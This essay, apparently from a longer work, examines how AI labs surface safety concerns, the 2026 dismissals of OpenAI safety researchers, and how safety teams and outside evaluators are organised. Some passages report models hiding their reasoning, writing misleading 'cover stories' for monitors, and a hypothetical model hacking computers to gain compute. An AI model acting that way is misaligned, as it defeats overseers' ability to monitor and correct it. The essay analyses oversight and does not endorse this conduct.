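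Alignment research sometimes needs stricter standards than machine learning does. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that machine-learning standards suit average performance, while alignment researchers have to rule out rare disasters. If a method works 99.9% of the time, an alignment researcher may reasonably ask about the other 0.1%, even if an engineer reasonably calls the method excellent. Navaie does not think alignment researchers meet this standard themselves. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

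Putting a safety concern into engineering terms early probably does more harm when people are still working out what the danger is than when they are trying to catch a known one. METR asked Anthropic whether a model's reasoning had received negative reward, and engineers could answer because the question was in plain machine-learning terms. Before that, someone had to think that rewarding tidy reasoning might teach a model to hide things, and a reviewer who demanded an experiment on the first day might have discouraged that thought. A lab can give such ideas some time in private, but an engineer can't act on a warning until somebody puts it into terms that apply to code.

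### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". It did not say what the information was.

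Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, give a different account of each case:

- Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The letter says that he tried to follow policies which the company was still developing as the investigation went on.
- Mikita Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
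- Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it. IT staff failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied that there had been a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

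An outsider can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, and Wang's description of an email account left open doesn't involve a safety dispute. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he thought the public needed to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. The policies in force at the time, the messages themselves and any approvals from managers would settle much of the argument.

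Whatever the motive, Korbak and Balesni were acting as translators, explaining OpenAI and outsiders to each other. Other staff may have fewer such conversations if they can't tell which ones might get them fired. According to the letter, its authors' former colleagues have become afraid to speak. The authors have an interest in saying so and no longer work at OpenAI, but even moderate caution could matter. In the earlier formula for hidden profiles, a fact that four people know comes up 76% of the time if each mentions it with a probability of 0.3. If fear halves that probability to 0.15, the figure falls to 48% (1 − 0.85⁴).

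The letter is also useful evidence on whether people at OpenAI lack understanding. Korbak had helped to find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. The letter quotes a public statement by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that such monitoring is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The dismissed researchers and a senior leader describe the danger in the same words. If OpenAI then built models that are even harder to monitor, it would be hard to blame a failure to understand the argument. Carlile would call the obstacle a boundary of interest, since a company may fear losing to rivals who accept the risk. The researchers propose coordination across the industry, which fits that diagnosis better than more explanation would.

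### Testimony from leavers and unnamed sources

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards. He knew the company's written rules well, having overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and repeated the charge to NPR's Scott Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

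Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and then fixing the problems it finds. In his view, this guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant and thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

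Robinson led the writing of many of these documents and still thought the trouble lay elsewhere, which counts against relying on better documents. But his criticism does not fit neatly under either explanation of missed problems. Trial and error is a way of gaining understanding, and some dangers are hard to foresee without trying a system out. Robinson objects to the harm this can cause, and people who understand the dangers equally well can disagree about how much harm is acceptable. He was also criticising a whole culture, so his comments don't show whether people failed to notice particular warnings, recognise them, pass them on or act on them.

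In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described debates over whether to keep the strongest models inside the companies or even stop training new ones. Some said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

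Mills reports these two complaints together, but they are different. A better briefing might help an executive who is out of touch and doesn't understand the danger, but one who chooses profit may already understand it perfectly. Staff whose manager rejects their advice usually can't tell which is the reason, and the difference may not matter much to them.

The companies responded more to the second complaint than to the first. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model. It also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's responsibility starts in training.

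#### How far to trust them

People who are unhappy with a company are more likely to leave it, and more likely to write about it when they do. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, and 40 of them think managers ignore warnings. In a year, 10% of those 40 leave, and so do 2% of the other 160. That makes 4 critics and about 3.2 others. If half of the departing critics speak out and a tenth of the others do, the critics' share of the public statements is

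2 ÷ (2 + 0.32) ≈ 86%

although they were only 20% of the staff. Public resignations are therefore a poor guide to how common an opinion is. They are a better guide to specific facts, such as who approved a launch on what date, because a record can confirm or refute those however the speaker feels.

Some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help, but it would be hard to interpret. Someone who still owns a large stake is criticising the company against their own financial interest. Someone who has sold everything has no shares to lose by being honest, or by being careless about the consequences. Current staff have salaries and shares to protect, so their silence isn't good evidence that they are satisfied.

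Anonymity lets sources speak without risking their jobs, which clearly matters after the October dismissals, but it also keeps readers from judging what each source was in a position to know. Two dozen colleagues who talk to each other may be repeating one person's impression. Mills's sources also include people outside the companies, and the report does not say how many people declined to talk or disagreed, so readers can't convert the number of sources into a share of the workforce.

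The dismissed researchers mention a petition on pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Petitions attract people who already agree with them, but this one is evidence that concern about speed extended beyond the few employees who left.

### Embedding safety staff or keeping them separate

These disputes followed two reorganisations at OpenAI. The first, in July 2026, merged safety and research under one vice president. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving at the time.

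The second change, which CTech described as the end of the Preparedness team, is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the Financial Times's report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI then denied it, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for particular subjects, so the dispute is mostly about whether that still counts as a team.

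Catching problems depends more on whether anybody puts the subjects together. Constantin thought that no single team now had the whole picture. Specialists in hacking and in self-improvement might each judge a model tolerable, even though a model with both abilities could break into other computers to get more computing power for its own research. Jain could connect the two subjects if she had the time to understand each one and the authority to act on what she learned. A named safety lead played a similar role in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents.

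Embedding clearly helps understanding, because a safety researcher who sits with a reinforcement learning team hears about changes before anyone writes them up. Such a researcher would have had a fair chance of seeing the invented engineer's four lines of code. But the team's manager may also control the researcher's pay and promotion. In the invented lab from the first section, staff caught about 20% of problems when they recognised 40% of the signals they noticed and managers acted on 80% of the concerns that reached them. If embedding doubled the recognition rate to 80% but halved the rate at which managers acted to 40%, the lab would still catch about 20%.

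A lab could try to get both benefits by having safety staff work beside the model builders while someone else hires, pays and promotes the safety staff. NASA moved towards this after the Columbia accident by setting up an independent route for disagreements. OpenAI's merger put both groups under one executive, but the company still cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns two months later, which is evidence that the merger had not silenced its safety staff. However, the Hugging Face breach had by then made everyone more cautious, so the cancellation was not much of a test of the merger's effect in a quieter year.

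In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for a more complete separation, urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. People who leave can speak more freely, and a company that struggles to replace them may have to change. But they would soon lose touch with training methods, as Collins lost touch with the physicists. If all 40 critics left the hypothetical lab of 200, the next engineer to change a grader would also have fewer colleagues likely to object.

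#### Outside evaluators with employees' access

Outside evaluators who work inside a lab could combine close contact with independence. According to Korbak and colleagues, Sam Altman publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep this promise and feared that it would use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access.

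Outside researchers spent six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. With access of this kind, an evaluator could spend months learning which measurements the engineers trust and which they privately ignore, as Collins did among the gravitational-wave physicists. This access would matter even more if labs stopped releasing their strongest models, because no public users would then discover problems such as ChatGPT's flattery.

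The evaluators would still need terms that let them publish their findings. They might also be less independent than they look. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that friendships and funding connect people across the whole field. That background helps them ask good questions about training, but it may also lead them to accept things a complete outsider would challenge.

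An evaluator also can't learn much from employees who are afraid to talk. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he says he lost it because of how he did so. He and his colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without clear rules, a cautious employee may answer an evaluator's questions but not volunteer facts the evaluator didn't think to ask about.
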